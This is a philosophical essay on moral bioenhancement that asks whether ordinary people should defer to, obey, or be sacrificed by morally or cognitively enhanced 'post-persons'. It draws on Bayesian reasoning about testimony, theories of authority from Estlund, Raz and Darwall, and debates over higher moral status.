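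*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) gives the million a better reason to distrust their own view. In one of its examples, a couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money. They ask a friend, because they would benefit from a yes and suspect that this is biasing their judgement. The million have far more to gain from believing that nobody may kill them. But the hundred million stand to gain from the opposite answer, so they are not impartial advisers as the friend is.

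Whether the million should believe the verdict also depends on what they would have to take on trust. In the mildest form of deference that Howell describes, people rely on someone else's knowledge of non-moral facts, such as how much animals can suffer. In a more troubling form, a man asks his priest to weigh values that the man already holds. Howell finds it most troubling when people adopt a wholly new value on somebody's word. The million already share a standard with the enhanced, so they might need only the milder kinds. But if the enhanced justify the killing by a higher moral status that the million can't comprehend, they are asking the million to adopt a new value.

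### Recognising a better judge

All this assumes that the million know who the better judges are. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls the difficulty of identifying such people the "credentials problem". To tell whether a supposed moral expert gives correct advice in hard cases, a person needs to know the correct answers, and anyone who knew them wouldn't need an expert.

Cholbi also holds that a moral expert must accept the correct moral theory and invoke it to support her advice. The million can see whether the enhanced argue from the standard that both sides share. But a bad judge can also appeal to the right standard, so the million still need to know whether the enhanced apply it well.

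Howell doubts that the problem is unique to morality. Someone who judges certain values well can check an adviser's record on those and then trust her on others. People also accept other people's word about who is reliable, as most of us do with scientists. And people often believe a source without first establishing that it is reliable, as a lost visitor does when a stranger gives directions. If we always had to establish reliability first, we would need a second source to vouch for the first and a third to vouch for the second, so we would never know anything.

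The million could use the first of these methods by checking what the enhanced have said about promises, theft or the fair division of an inheritance. A good record on such questions would be some evidence of good judgement about killing, though people who are scrupulous about money can still be callous about lives. The lost visitor's trust is reasonable mainly because the stranger's answer is plausible. The visitor would ask somebody else if the stranger said that the railway station was at the bottom of a lake.

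Advisers can also learn from what happens when people take their advice. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* defends the idea that hospital ethicists can be experts, but identifies the lack of good feedback on their performance as a central obstacle. Hospitals might at least follow up with patients and families after a difficult decision, but none of the million could follow the advice to die and then report whether it was good advice.

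### How reliable is reliable enough?

Sliwa describes a patient who goes to a trustworthy doctor with a headache and is told to take a spoonful of cyanide. She would be irrational to believe him, because even a reliable person's word is only one piece of evidence. She has to weigh his reliability against how unlikely his advice is to be right, given what she knows about cyanide.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how to do this. Let *p* be the probability that the killing is right before anyone hears the verdict, and let *r* be the judge's reliability. Suppose she errs equally often in both directions, so that she approves a right killing with probability *r* and a wrong one with probability 1 − *r*. Once she has approved the killing, the probability that it is right is

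*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)).

Suppose the judge is 99% reliable and the million initially give the killing a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. Out of 100,000 proposals like this one, 100 would be right and 99,900 wrong. The judge would approve 99 of the right ones, but also 999 of the wrong ones, so only 99 of her 1,098 approvals, about 9%, would be correct. If she were 99.99% reliable, she would approve practically all of the 100 right proposals and only about ten of the wrong ones, so about 91% of her approvals would be correct.

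| Probability before the verdict | 99% reliable | 99.9% reliable | 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The starting probability matters as much as the judge's reliability. If self-interest has misled the million, and an impartial person would have given the killing a 1 in 10 chance of being right, then even the 99% reliable judge should persuade them. If they start at 1 in 1,000, her verdict should still worry them, because it raises that chance to about 9%, but they should go on believing that the killing is probably wrong.

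The same arithmetic applies to the enhanced. If they share the starting probability of 1 in 1,000 and know they get such questions wrong one time in a hundred, they should suspect that their own conclusion is mistaken.

The million need to know how likely it is that a killing the judge approves is right, and her overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. A judge who condemned every proposed killing without thinking would be right 999 times in 1,000. The probability depends most on how often the judge approves killings that are wrong. If she approved only one in 10,000 of those, her approval would raise the probability that a killing was right to 83%, even if she also condemned half of the killings that were right.

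Her reliability must also hold for this kind of case. Suppose she has answered 10,000 moral questions, 50 of them about killing large numbers of people, and got only those 50 wrong. She is 99.5% reliable overall, but has been wrong every time on the kind of question that matters to the million. To be 95% confident that she approves fewer than one in 10,000 proposals for wrongful killings, they would need to see her judge about 30,000 such proposals without approving any. They would also have to know, without relying on her, that the killings would be wrong. Ideally, she would have stood to gain from many of them, as she does now.

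The unanimity of the hundred million would be much stronger evidence if they had reached their conclusions independently. Approval from two independent judges, each 99% reliable, would raise the probability that the killing is right from 1 in 1,000 to about 91%, and a third judge's approval would raise it to 99.9%. But the hundred million may have had the same enhancement, learned from one another, and stand to gain in the same way, so they may all make the same mistake. If a shared flaw leads them all to approve one wrong killing in a hundred, their unanimous approval can't raise the probability above about 9%, however many of them there are. The million would learn more from a few judges enhanced by different means in another country, with no claim on the territory.

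### When the verdict counts against the judge

The calculation so far has assumed that the judges are as reliable as they seem, but their verdict is also evidence about their reliability. A patient whose doctor recommends cyanide may reasonably wonder whether the doctor is drunk, and the million may likewise wonder whether the enhancement worked.

Suppose the million are 95% confident that the hundred million are enhanced, and that enhanced judges are 99.99% reliable. There is a 5% chance that the procedure failed and produced sincere people who would approve one in ten killings like this, whether right or wrong. Enhanced judges would approve only about 11 in 10,000, so judges whose enhancement failed are about ninety times as likely to approve. After hearing the verdict, the million should be only 17% confident that the judges are enhanced, and should give the killing a 16% chance of being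 right. If they had assumed that the enhancement worked, they would have given it a 91% chance.

Given these numbers, the million could still have good reason to believe the judges. If they were 99.9% confident in the enhancement before hearing the verdict, they should now think it 83% likely that the killing is right. But the credentials problem makes it hard to acquire that much confidence beforehand.

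A verdict counts against a judge when a bad judge would be more likely to reach it than a good one. Greed or callousness could explain a decision by the hundred million to kill the million and take what they have. Surprise alone isn't enough to count against them. If the hundred million announced that they ought to give the million half of their own resources, that would also be surprising, but neither greed nor callousness would explain it.

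Rakić predicts that post-persons would probably spare ordinary people. The more confidently he predicts this, the more a decision to kill should make people doubt that the killers are post-persons. Crutchfield's comparison of post-persons with the best people who have ever lived supports the same doubt. Rakić tells people to accept what post-persons judge to be morally preferable, but they can do so only if they can tell who the post-persons are. A decision to annihilate ordinary people is some of the best evidence they have about whether those who made it are post-persons.

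Agar later gave a reason to think enhancement might sometimes go wrong in this way. *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?* reports his argument that normal moral judgement depends on a balance among several capacities, so strengthening only some of them is likely to lead to mistakes. For example, someone with a much stronger concern for total welfare, but no stronger respect for individuals, might sincerely decide to sacrifice a million people. The article replies that a person can be especially strong in one aspect of morality without judging worse overall. That is surely true of some people, so the imbalance Agar describes might explain the verdict but doesn't prove the judges wrong. Agar had also recommended deferring to people with cognitive enhancements, and this argument concerns a different kind of enhancement.

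### Verdicts that once looked appalling

The danger in this reasoning is that if people may treat every verdict that appals them as a sign of a bad judge, no judge can ever correct them. Many slaveholders thought abolition was monstrous, and Huck Finn believed he was doing wrong by helping Jim escape slavery. A slaveholder who gave abolition a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right could have used Bayes' rule to dismiss the abolitionists as fanatics. He would have been badly wrong despite correct arithmetic, because his prejudice had set the starting probability.

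The million can't escape this danger completely, but they can look for differences between their case and the slaveholder's. Abolitionists described what happened on plantations and slave ships, and pointed out that enslaved people loved their children and suffered as anyone else would. Slaveholders didn't have to trust that abolitionists had superior minds. They could check much of this by looking around them or by listening to people who had escaped, though many had a financial interest in not doing so. If the enhanced say only that the million wouldn't understand, they give the million nothing comparable to check.

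Another test is to ask the people whose treatment is in question. Enslaved people overwhelmingly wanted the freedom abolition promised, but the people the enhanced propose to kill do not want to die. This test is fallible, since people may sincerely object to losing something they were never entitled to, as slaveholders did. But the million, unlike the slaveholders, would be losing their own lives rather than power over other people.

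A society can usually learn from a reform after adopting it. People who feared that freed slaves could not live as citizens could later see that they were wrong. If killing the million was a mistake, the survivors might eventually realise it, but they could do nothing for the victims. Himmler and others sincerely judged that whole populations should die and called for their deaths, which gives us little reason to trust the next people who do so.

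None of this would justify the million in refusing to listen, because they may have missed something. Perhaps they all carry a dormant infection that will one day kill everyone in the territory, and only the enhanced have noticed. That would be a good reason to reconsider, but the enhanced could show them the test results, so the million would not have to take the danger on trust.

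## Does better judgement give a right to decide for others?

Suppose the hundred million enhanced people lay out all their evidence, and the million less enhanced people come to believe that the enhanced are the better judges and even that the killing is right. The enhanced then order the million to report to a clinic on the first of the month. Do the million have a duty to go because the enhanced ordered it?

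Whether the enhanced have a right to decide for others depends on whether they have practical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts this with theoretical authority, which a doctor has when her diagnosis gives a patient reason to believe he has asthma. A practical authority gives people reasons to act that don't depend on the merits of each order. If a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers have to keep to it even if 60 would have been just as safe. If the hundred million had this authority, their order would likewise give the million a duty they didn't already have.

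### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to rule from knowledge of what should be done. He replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. But he observes that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from the doctor's expertise. Anyone who wants to derive authority from expertise needs a further premise.

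In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund applied this to the suggestion that economists should get extra votes because they know best. He explained in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that his question wasn't rhetorical. He thinks there can be legitimate bosses, but that knowing best isn't enough to make someone a legitimate boss.

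Estlund's reason is that a claim to authority must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. The view that one race has a right to rule others doesn't qualify, so an objection based on it can't defeat a political arrangement. But a point of view can qualify without being true. Even if the pope has direct access to God's will, Estlund argues, it doesn't follow that anyone may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

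Reasonable people could doubt that the hundred million enhanced are good judges of this killing. They stand to gain from it, they can't show a record of judging similar cases correctly, and their verdict is some evidence that their enhancement failed. On Estlund's view, these doubts block the claim to authority even if the million don't share them, because it is enough that some qualified person could. Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* raises a different difficulty, that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. Moral enhancement might one day overcome that difficulty, but it wouldn't overcome Estlund's, which applies to genuine experts too.

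The enhanced could reply that people with such poor moral judgement don't have a qualified point of view. Estlund leaves the list of disqualifications open, so his definition doesn't rule this out. But if people could be disqualified just for judging worse than their would-be rulers, any group of experts could dismiss everyone who doubted them, and the requirement would protect nobody.

Critics have found Estlund's requirement poorly supported. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006), Caplan argued that "because I know best" seems a much better reason than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's appeal to acceptability comes close to a circular defence of democracy. *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011) records that David Copp called one of the requirement's key features a stipulation, and that Gerald Gaus found the argument for it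 "very modest". These complaints are fair, since anyone who thinks that only true objections matter will want a reason to give weight to mistaken ones. But refuting the requirement would not show that better judgement gives the enhanced a right to decide for others.

*Estlund on Epistocracy* agrees that Estlund's argument fails to block every form of rule by experts. It suggests another reason why greater expertise may not warrant greater authority, which is that the available options may depend on who is choosing. The million might share land and knowledge with people who governed jointly with them, but hide both from people who were considering whether to kill them. A joint government that chose imperfectly could then do better than enhanced rulers who chose the best of a worse set of options.

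### A vote of a hundred to one

The enhanced can also say that they outnumber the others. Suppose the territory is a democracy, and the million vote in a referendum on their own deaths and lose.

Estlund's own theory gives some support to the winners, because he thinks democratic decisions can be binding even when they are mistaken. He compares them to jury verdicts. After a properly conducted trial, a jailer must not release a prisoner he believes is innocent, and vigilantes must leave an acquitted man alone. Trials have this force partly because they tend to reach correct verdicts, unlike coin tosses. Similarly, a citizen may have to pay a tax that is higher than justice allows.

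But Estlund assumes that the tax leaves her enough for a decent life. He says there must be limits to what a democracy can impose, but doesn't try to say what they are. A law to kill a million harmless citizens is beyond any plausible limit. John Locke, who based political authority on consent, held that even consent can't give a government power "to destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects.

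The million haven't consented anyway, and staying in the territory doesn't count as consent. David Hume compared people who stay in the country of their birth to a man carried aboard a ship without his agreement. The man doesn't accept the captain's authority merely by not jumping into the sea.

Estlund argues that people can be under an authority without actually consenting to it, if it would be wrong of them to refuse. He calls this normative consent. For example, if a friend who has given a man a great deal of help asks him to clean her garage under her direction, he may be wrong to refuse. Estlund sees no reason why an immoral refusal should free the man from the duty to follow her instructions.

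The enhanced might claim authority over the million on the ground that the million would be wrong to refuse it. They would first have to show that morality requires people to give up their lives so that others can be 1% better off. Even that would establish only a duty to go to the clinic. A man who wrongly refuses to lend his car has not given anyone permission to take it. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2009) accordingly applies this kind of argument, known as normative consent, to authority but not to coercion or other invasive acts. If some of the million stayed at home, the enhanced would need a separate justification for forcing them to go, and another for killing them.

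### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a premise of the kind that Estlund finds missing. On the service conception, which Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, restates and defends, authorities are legitimate when they help people do what those people already have reason to do. Consider a captain who has to bring her ship into an unfamiliar harbour with the help of a local pilot. The pilot has authority over her steering if four things are true:

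1. His directions rest on reasons that already apply to her, such as keeping the ship off the rocks, and not on his own convenience.
2. She will act on those reasons better if she follows his directions than if she follows her own judgement. This is Raz's normal justification thesis.
3. On this matter, getting it right is more important than deciding for herself. *The Service Conception* calls this the independence condition.
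4. She can know that he is a reliable pilot.

When the pilot tells her to turn, his direction replaces her assessment of the channel. If she weighed it against her fear of the rocks, she would count the rocks twice, because he has already taken them into account. He has authority only where the conditions hold, so he has none over whom she marries.

Raz's test does not automatically favour the million. People have moral reasons as well as self-interested ones, so an authority that collects taxes for the poor may help taxpayers act on their reasons while leaving them worse off. If total utilitarianism is true and gives everyone reasons to act on it, each of the million has a reason to help produce the greatest sum of welfare, and obeying the order might be the way to do so. If Williams is right that people's reasons depend on their motives, a woman who wants to bring up her daughter may have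 no reason to die, and obeying would then make her worse at acting on the reasons she has.

The enhanced also need to be reliable about orders to die in particular. If only one proposed killing in a thousand is right, the 99% reliable judge from the previous section would order about ten wrong killings for every right one. People who always obeyed her orders to die would act on their reasons about a tenth as often as people who always ignored them. A 99.99% reliable judge would order about ten right killings for every wrong one, so people who obeyed would act on their reasons more often. This comparison counts both kinds of mistake equally. If dying wrongly is worse than surviving wrongly, the judge would have to be even more reliable. The enhanced could therefore judge most questions much better than the million and still fail Raz's test on this one. They could also pass it without the million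 being able to know, in which case the fourth condition would not hold.

Even flawless judges would have to meet the independence condition. Most people think it matters that they choose their own spouse, religion and career, even if someone else would choose better. The choice of whether to go on living seems to matter in the same way, since a person who loses it loses all the others too.

The enhanced may object that the million's existence isn't a private matter, because it uses up resources that others could enjoy. A drunk driver, likewise, can't claim a right to decide for himself how fast to drive. This is a good argument for authority over the resources, and a legitimate government could tell the million, like anyone else, to use less water or give up some land. But such an order would regulate what they do to others and let them run the rest of their lives, whereas obeying the order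 to report to the clinic would end their lives.

Many people think a state may conscript soldiers for a just war and order some of them to hold a position that they probably won't survive. If they are right, an order can be deadly and still be within someone's authority to give. But such a state is defending people who are in danger, usually including the soldiers' own families, and a fair draft exposes everyone of fighting age to a similar risk. The hundred million, by contrast, are in no danger and will not have to report to the clinic themselves.

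### To whom is compliance owed?

Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, thinks that passing Raz's test is the wrong kind of reason for someone to have authority. Suppose a man learning the piano would make the best progress if he treated every instruction from his neighbour, a retired teacher, as binding. If he skips the scales she tells him to practise, he is being foolish. But unless he has agreed to be her pupil, he hasn't wronged her, and she can't demand an explanation.

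A promise, by contrast, creates more than a good reason to act. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint*, which discusses Darwall's book of that name, gives the example of a seller who has delivered ten guns in exchange for a promise of ten pounds of butter. The seller has the authority to demand the butter, and the buyer is accountable to him. Darwall thinks that this authority, the demand, the reason it creates and the accountability each imply the others. In a passage that *Theoretical Anarchism* quotes, he adds that nobody can establish any of them from premises that don't already involve one of them.

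If this is right, better judgement could at most entitle the hundred million to tell the million that they are making a mistake, not to demand that they turn up at the clinic. But if the million have a right to life, they can demand not to be killed. Darwall, in *Value of Autonomy*, follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that rights matter morally because they let people make claims on one another and so "look others in the eye". A woman who tells the enhanced that they may not kill her is claiming something they owe her, and she can claim it even if her judgement is worse than theirs.

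Raz has not conceded the point. In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) examines Raz's reply to one of Darwall's counterexamples and finds that the reply seems to rest on two principles about knowledge. Raz has also considered the milder complaint that his theory leaves out a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, which might come from consent or from identifying with a community. The million share a territory with the enhanced, but it would be strange to ask them to identify with a community that has decided to kill them all.

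A defender of Raz could add that accountability sometimes follows from reasons that already apply to a person. If the captain can keep her passengers safe only by obeying the pilot, the passengers can demand that she obey him. This is true, but she owes it to them to obey because she has already agreed to carry them safely. The enhanced would have to show that the million already owe them something they can provide only by dying.

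### Parents, doctors and courts

Parents have authority over their children without the children's consent, partly because they know better. Why shouldn't morally enhanced people likewise be guardians of the less enhanced?

Guardians are supposed to act for the good of the people in their care. A father may make his daughter have a painful injection, but he may not sell her kidney to pay for her brothers' education, however much they would benefit. Doctors who override a patient's wishes also usually appeal to the patient's own good, and even that is controversial when the patient is a competent adult. When doctors and parents agree to stop treating a dying child, they have to argue that further treatment would not be in the child's interests. In the shared-territory case, the killing takes 200 units of welfare from each victim, and most of the people who order it would benefit. A court would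 normally replace a guardian who had such a conflict of interest.

Guardians occasionally impose a sacrifice for someone else's sake. In 1969 Kentucky's highest court allowed surgeons to take a kidney from Jerry Strunk, a man with a severe intellectual disability, and give it to his brother Tommy, who was dying of kidney disease. But the judges justified this by Jerry's own good, reasoning that he depended on Tommy so much that losing him would be worse for Jerry than losing a kidney. That reasoning could not apply to the million, because they would not be alive to enjoy the company of the people they had helped.

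The million have good lives ahead of them. If death were instead good for them, as Metzinger's imaginary machine concluded about future self-conscious beings, the enhanced would have a better case for guardianship, because they would be claiming to act as doctors do.

Guardianship also ends when a child becomes able to run her own life, and it doesn't resume because someone else is wiser. The million can already understand reasons, make plans and answer for what they do. If having worse judgement than someone else were enough to make an adult a ward, most ordinary adults would already be wards of the wisest among them, and the hundred million would become wards as soon as anyone produced a better enhancement.

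### Losing a place among equals

The enhanced might still claim that ordinary people no longer belong in the institutions that decide such things. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes how this could come about. Most people think adults may set up democratic institutions even though children can't vote in them and some cognitively disabled adults can't understand them. If much more capable beings existed, they might have a similar right to set up institutions too complicated for ordinary people to take part in. Enhancement would then have increased the range of harms that others are permitted to do to the unenhanced, and Douglas suggests that this might itself be a harm.

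Douglas doesn't conclude that society should prohibit enhancement. Enhancement may also bring benefits, such as faster scientific progress or fewer unjust acts of violence, and he thinks nobody can call the harms decisive before weighing them against these benefits.

The comparison with children doesn't justify letting the enhanced decide whether others live. Children can't vote, but nobody may kill them to make room for adults. Likewise, a right to exclude people from a parliament doesn't include a right to kill them. Exclusion would also weaken the case for obedience. People have reason to respect a vote they lost partly because they had a vote, and those excluded would lack that reason.

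Robert Sparrow is more worried about moral enhancement in particular. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), he argues that if some people could be reliably identified as more moral than others by their biology, this would seriously challenge the ideal of political equality. He adds that even a bogus science of moral enhancement could help authoritarians seize power.

Estlund's distinction answers the first of these worries. People already differ greatly in moral judgement, and democracies don't give extra votes to kind people or take votes away from callous ones. If political equality never depended on everyone's judging equally well, better evidence of the differences wouldn't refute it. But the distinction doesn't answer the worry about authoritarians, because the expert/boss fallacy is tempting and people may well commit it once they have seen brain scans of their moral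 superiors.

Alfred Archer's *Moral Enhancement and Those Left Behind* (2016) describes a subtler loss. Douglas suggested that unenhanced people would benefit from living among people with better moral characters. Archer replies that widespread enhancement would raise the standards for praise and blame. Suppose nearly every passenger on Rakić's bus gladly gave up a seat. A tired man who gave up his after a struggle would get little credit, and one who failed to would get more blame than he does now. If the hundred million were all willing to die for small benefits to others, they might regard the million's refusal as contemptible.

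One reply is that blame should depend on what a person could reasonably have done, not on what most of her neighbours do. A beginner doesn't play the violin worse because professionals have moved into her street. But people do judge one another by comparison, so Archer's loss could be real even if the new standards were unfair. It still wouldn't give anyone a right to the million's lives, just as the stingiest man in town doesn't lose his right to his house because his neighbours are generous.

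### Acting without authority

A better reply than any of these is for the hundred million to withdraw the order, stop claiming authority, and argue that people often do justifiable things to one another without having authority over them.

Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. She has no authority over the owner, and nobody has given her permission, but few people would say she should have frozen to death. Some philosophers similarly hold that a state can be justified in issuing and enforcing commands whether or not anyone has a duty to obey them.

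Even a deadly act can be justified. Many people believe that a pilot in a just war may destroy an arms factory although he foresees that the explosion will kill some nearby residents. But he has no authority over those people, and they have no duty to submit to the bombing.

This reply shows that the arguments of Estlund, Raz and Darwall about authority can't settle whether the killing is wrong. A total utilitarian can accept that the enhanced have no right to be obeyed and still think they should go ahead. But Rakić claimed that people ought to act in accordance with the judgement of post-persons, and anyone who relies on justification alone can no longer derive that duty from the judges' authority. Any duty the million have to cooperate must come from the merits of what is being done to them, which leaves open whether they may fight back.

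Estlund would not excuse the enhanced so readily, because he applies the acceptability requirement to coercion as well as to authority. One might make an exception for a freezing hiker, who acts once in desperation and doesn't try to govern anybody. But the hundred million have deliberated, decided for everyone in the territory and organised the clinics, which is an act of government even if one calls it an emergency measure.

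The case also differs from an emergency like the hiker's. She will die if she stays outside, she can't reach the owner to ask him, and she can pay for the furniture later. The hundred million will live very well if they do nothing, the million have already said no, and no one can compensate them once they are dead. If the dormant infection were real, that could change, though the enhanced would still have to rule out treatment and quarantine before considering killing anyone.

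Emergencies also show that this kind of justification depends little on the quality of the agent's judgement. The hiker may enter the cabin because she would otherwise freeze. She doesn't have to be wise or good, and an experienced mountaineer in the same storm would have no greater right to break the window. If something at stake in the shared territory did justify killing a million people, an ordinary person who knew about it would be as justified in doing so as an enhanced one.

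## Does higher moral status permit sacrificing those below it?

Even without claiming to judge better, the enhanced could argue that they should get their way because they have higher moral status. People save a child before a cat, and few think this wrongs the cat. If the hundred million are post-persons, perhaps their moral status exceeds that of the million as a person's exceeds a cat's.

This argument doesn't depend on moral wisdom. Agar's post-persons owe their higher status to cognitive enhancement, which need not make anyone kind. A selfish post-person would therefore have a stronger claim than the kindest of the million, even if the million were better moral judges.

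### Is there anything above a person?

Buchanan treats personhood as the highest threshold of moral status. He points out that some people reason about what to do much better than others, but nobody thinks this makes it less wrong to kill the poorer reasoners. He adds that nobody has described what a higher threshold would be like.

Agar replies that the equality of ordinary people is compatible with two kinds of threshold. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement affects status. Beyond a weak one, moderate improvements don't affect it but very large ones may. A Spanish language school, for example, uses weak thresholds to sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in ability, but they all get the same lessons until they improve enough to move up. All human beings who can reason practically might similarly share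 one moral status, with a higher one above it.

That shows only that a higher status is possible, so Agar argues by induction that it is also likely. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no upper limit, so it would be surprising if moral status stopped rising exactly at the human level. He compares this with the search for intelligent life on other planets, but considers his own argument stronger because it starts from three known statuses rather than one inhabited planet.

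Mihailov and Dragomir (2018), in *Will cognitive enhancement create post-persons?*, reject the comparison. Rocks have no moral status, so counting them as having very low status inflates the evidence, which really consists of two cases. An astronomer who infers that there is life elsewhere also relies on a great deal of physics and biology that explains how life could arise on other planets, and she is looking for another instance of something already known. Agar infers an unknown kind of status from known kinds, with no theory of what produces a new one.

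It can be reasonable to infer an unknown kind of thing from known ones. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev correctly predicted several undiscovered elements from a repeating pattern among the roughly sixty known ones. Mihailov and Dragomir accept that such inferences can work when the known kinds form a series, but point out that Agar's don't. On his own account, animals count because they can feel, and persons have a higher status because they can reason, which is a different ability rather than a greater degree of the same one.

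They also observe that history has tended towards inclusion, as women, children, disabled people and some animals have gained rights. This is weaker evidence against Agar, because it shows that people often placed others too low, and there could still be a status above everyone's.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan is more sympathetic to Agar's conclusion. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), he imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He suspects Buchanan is right about enhancements that only improve existing capacities. But self-consciousness seems to have emerged from improvements to simpler animal capacities, and something equally new might emerge from ours. Supra-persons might have a kind of free will that people only think they have, or they might experience another individual's mental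 states directly while reflecting on them from their own point of view. McMahan finds the view that nothing could ever rank above human beings "too congenial to be true", though he says his speculations prove nothing.

The ability to experience other minds would plausibly make someone a better moral agent, since she would know exactly what anyone she harmed felt. It is less clear why it would make killing her worse. A nurse who senses every patient's fear may be a better nurse, but she has no greater right to life than her colleagues. McMahan's example could therefore describe someone whose moral judgement or motives improve while her moral status stays the same.

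Michael Hauskeller, in his reply to Agar, thinks that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant. A rock has no status because nothing people do to it can hurt it. If he is right, the hundred million can't claim a higher status without naming a capacity that they have and the million lack, and explaining why that difference matters to how others may treat the million.

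Basing moral status on a different capacity can even reverse the ranking. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, bases it on vulnerability. Technologies that stimulate particular brain cells with light might one day let enhanced people choose their moods and turn down their pain. This would make them less vulnerable than ordinary people, so Gray concludes that their moral status would be lower. The argument seems to leave out what death takes from someone, since a woman who feels no fear or pain still loses her future. But it illustrates that greater abilities alone don't give a being higher moral status.

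### Degrees of inviolability

Even if post-persons could exist, it isn't obvious what extra protection a higher status would give them. People already think of one another as inviolable, meaning nobody may sacrifice one person for the greater benefit of others. If that protection is absolute, a higher status could not strengthen it.

McMahan answers that hardly anyone believes the right to life is absolute, since most people think it gives way when enough other lives are at stake. He thinks they are right, because an absolute ban makes enormous differences in what is permitted depend on trivial differences between acts. If torture were absolutely wrong, the mildest act that counts as torture would be forbidden even to prevent a catastrophe, while an act almost as bad that just falls short of torture might be allowed. He concludes that everyone is violable to some degree. Most people treat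 animals as highly violable and adult human beings as hardly violable at all.

Supra-persons could then be even less violable than ordinary people. Suppose everyone agreed that it takes saving roughly a thousand innocent people to justify killing one. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 950 or 900 supra-persons would also justify killing one ordinary person. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

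These figures don't clearly measure status, because McMahan also supposes that supra-persons live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being. Each of them would lose more by dying, so saving 900 of them might do as much good as saving a thousand ordinary people, even if everyone had the same status. A better test would compare killing two beings who have equally good futures but differ in intelligence. Many people would say that killing the cleverer one is no worse.

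In any case, McMahan compares lives with lives, and nobody in the shared-territory case will die if the enhanced go on sharing. Suppose, in the enhanced agents' favor, that small benefits can add up to the value of a life. Each killing gives a hundred enhanced agents ten units of welfare each. The total is 1,000 units, as much as one of them will have in the rest of his life. Each killing would therefore produce the equivalent of one enhanced life, while McMahan's illustration requires about 900. A difference in status of the size he describes falls far short of justifying the killing.

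The gap would have to be more like the one most people see between themselves and animals. McMahan remarks that most people, judging by their behaviour, think it permissible to kill an animal for a slightly more appealing meal. Agar expects a gap of that kind. Each class at the Spanish school covers a wide range of ability, so the lessons differ greatly from one class to the next, even though the best student in one may be almost as good as the weakest in the next. He thinks moral requirements would differ just as sharply between persons and post-persons.

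But a school teaches in classes because it can't afford a private tutor for everyone, and a student just below the line loses little by waiting a term. Letting a slight difference in ability decide whether others may kill someone for their own benefit would be as arbitrary as the line around torture that McMahan criticised. Buchanan likewise has to explain why a small difference in reasoning at the lower edge of personhood matters so much when large differences above it don't matter at all.

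### From emergencies to opportunities

Agar uses the term "supreme emergency" for a situation in which people sacrifice someone to prevent a disaster. For example, a government might send a few workers to their deaths in a failing nuclear reactor to save a town. Agar concedes that mere persons might not lose much if post-persons sacrificed them only in such emergencies, and that scientific progress might make up for the loss.

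He is more worried about supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing someone brings a great benefit instead of preventing a great harm. Opportunities are much more common than emergencies. Medical researchers may not kill a human subject to find a cure for other people's diseases, but they do kill monkeys for that purpose.

Agar considers two explanations of why nobody may sacrifice persons for a benefit. The first is that persons are capable of practical reason. They would keep that capacity, and so their protection, if post-persons came into existence. The second is that no one else involved has a higher status than persons. On this explanation, the arrival of post-persons would remove persons' protection without changing anything about them.

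Robert Nozick had raised the same issue in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked whether beings from another galaxy might be above us as we usually think we are above animals, and whether they could then use us merely as a means to a greater total benefit. He distinguished beings that may never be sacrificed from beings that may be sacrificed only for the sake of higher ones, and suggested that humans might be the second kind. People who never met higher beings couldn't tell which kind they were from how they treated one another, because in both cases morality would forbid them to sacrifice each other.

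Agar thinks induction favours the rank explanation. People feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on rhesus monkeys to treat human diseases, so wherever we find a gap in status, it seems permissible to sacrifice the lower being for the higher one.

The capacity explanation also permits feeding carrots to rabbits and experimenting on monkeys, because neither carrots nor monkeys have the capacity for practical reason that protects persons. The two explanations differ only in cases where beings capable of practical reason meet beings of higher moral status, which nobody has ever observed. Agar's examples therefore don't favor either explanation. They also depend on the experiments being permissible, which many people deny.

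Some evidence counts against combining the rank explanation with the idea that cognitive capacity determines status. McMahan notes that hardly anyone would sacrifice a severely cognitively disabled human to benefit others, even one whose psychological capacities are lower than those of some animals. If most people are right about this, either cognitive capacity doesn't determine rank or a lower rank doesn't permit sacrificing someone. Either conclusion could help the million, but McMahan doubts that most people's views about this are consistent, so those views aren't a secure defence.

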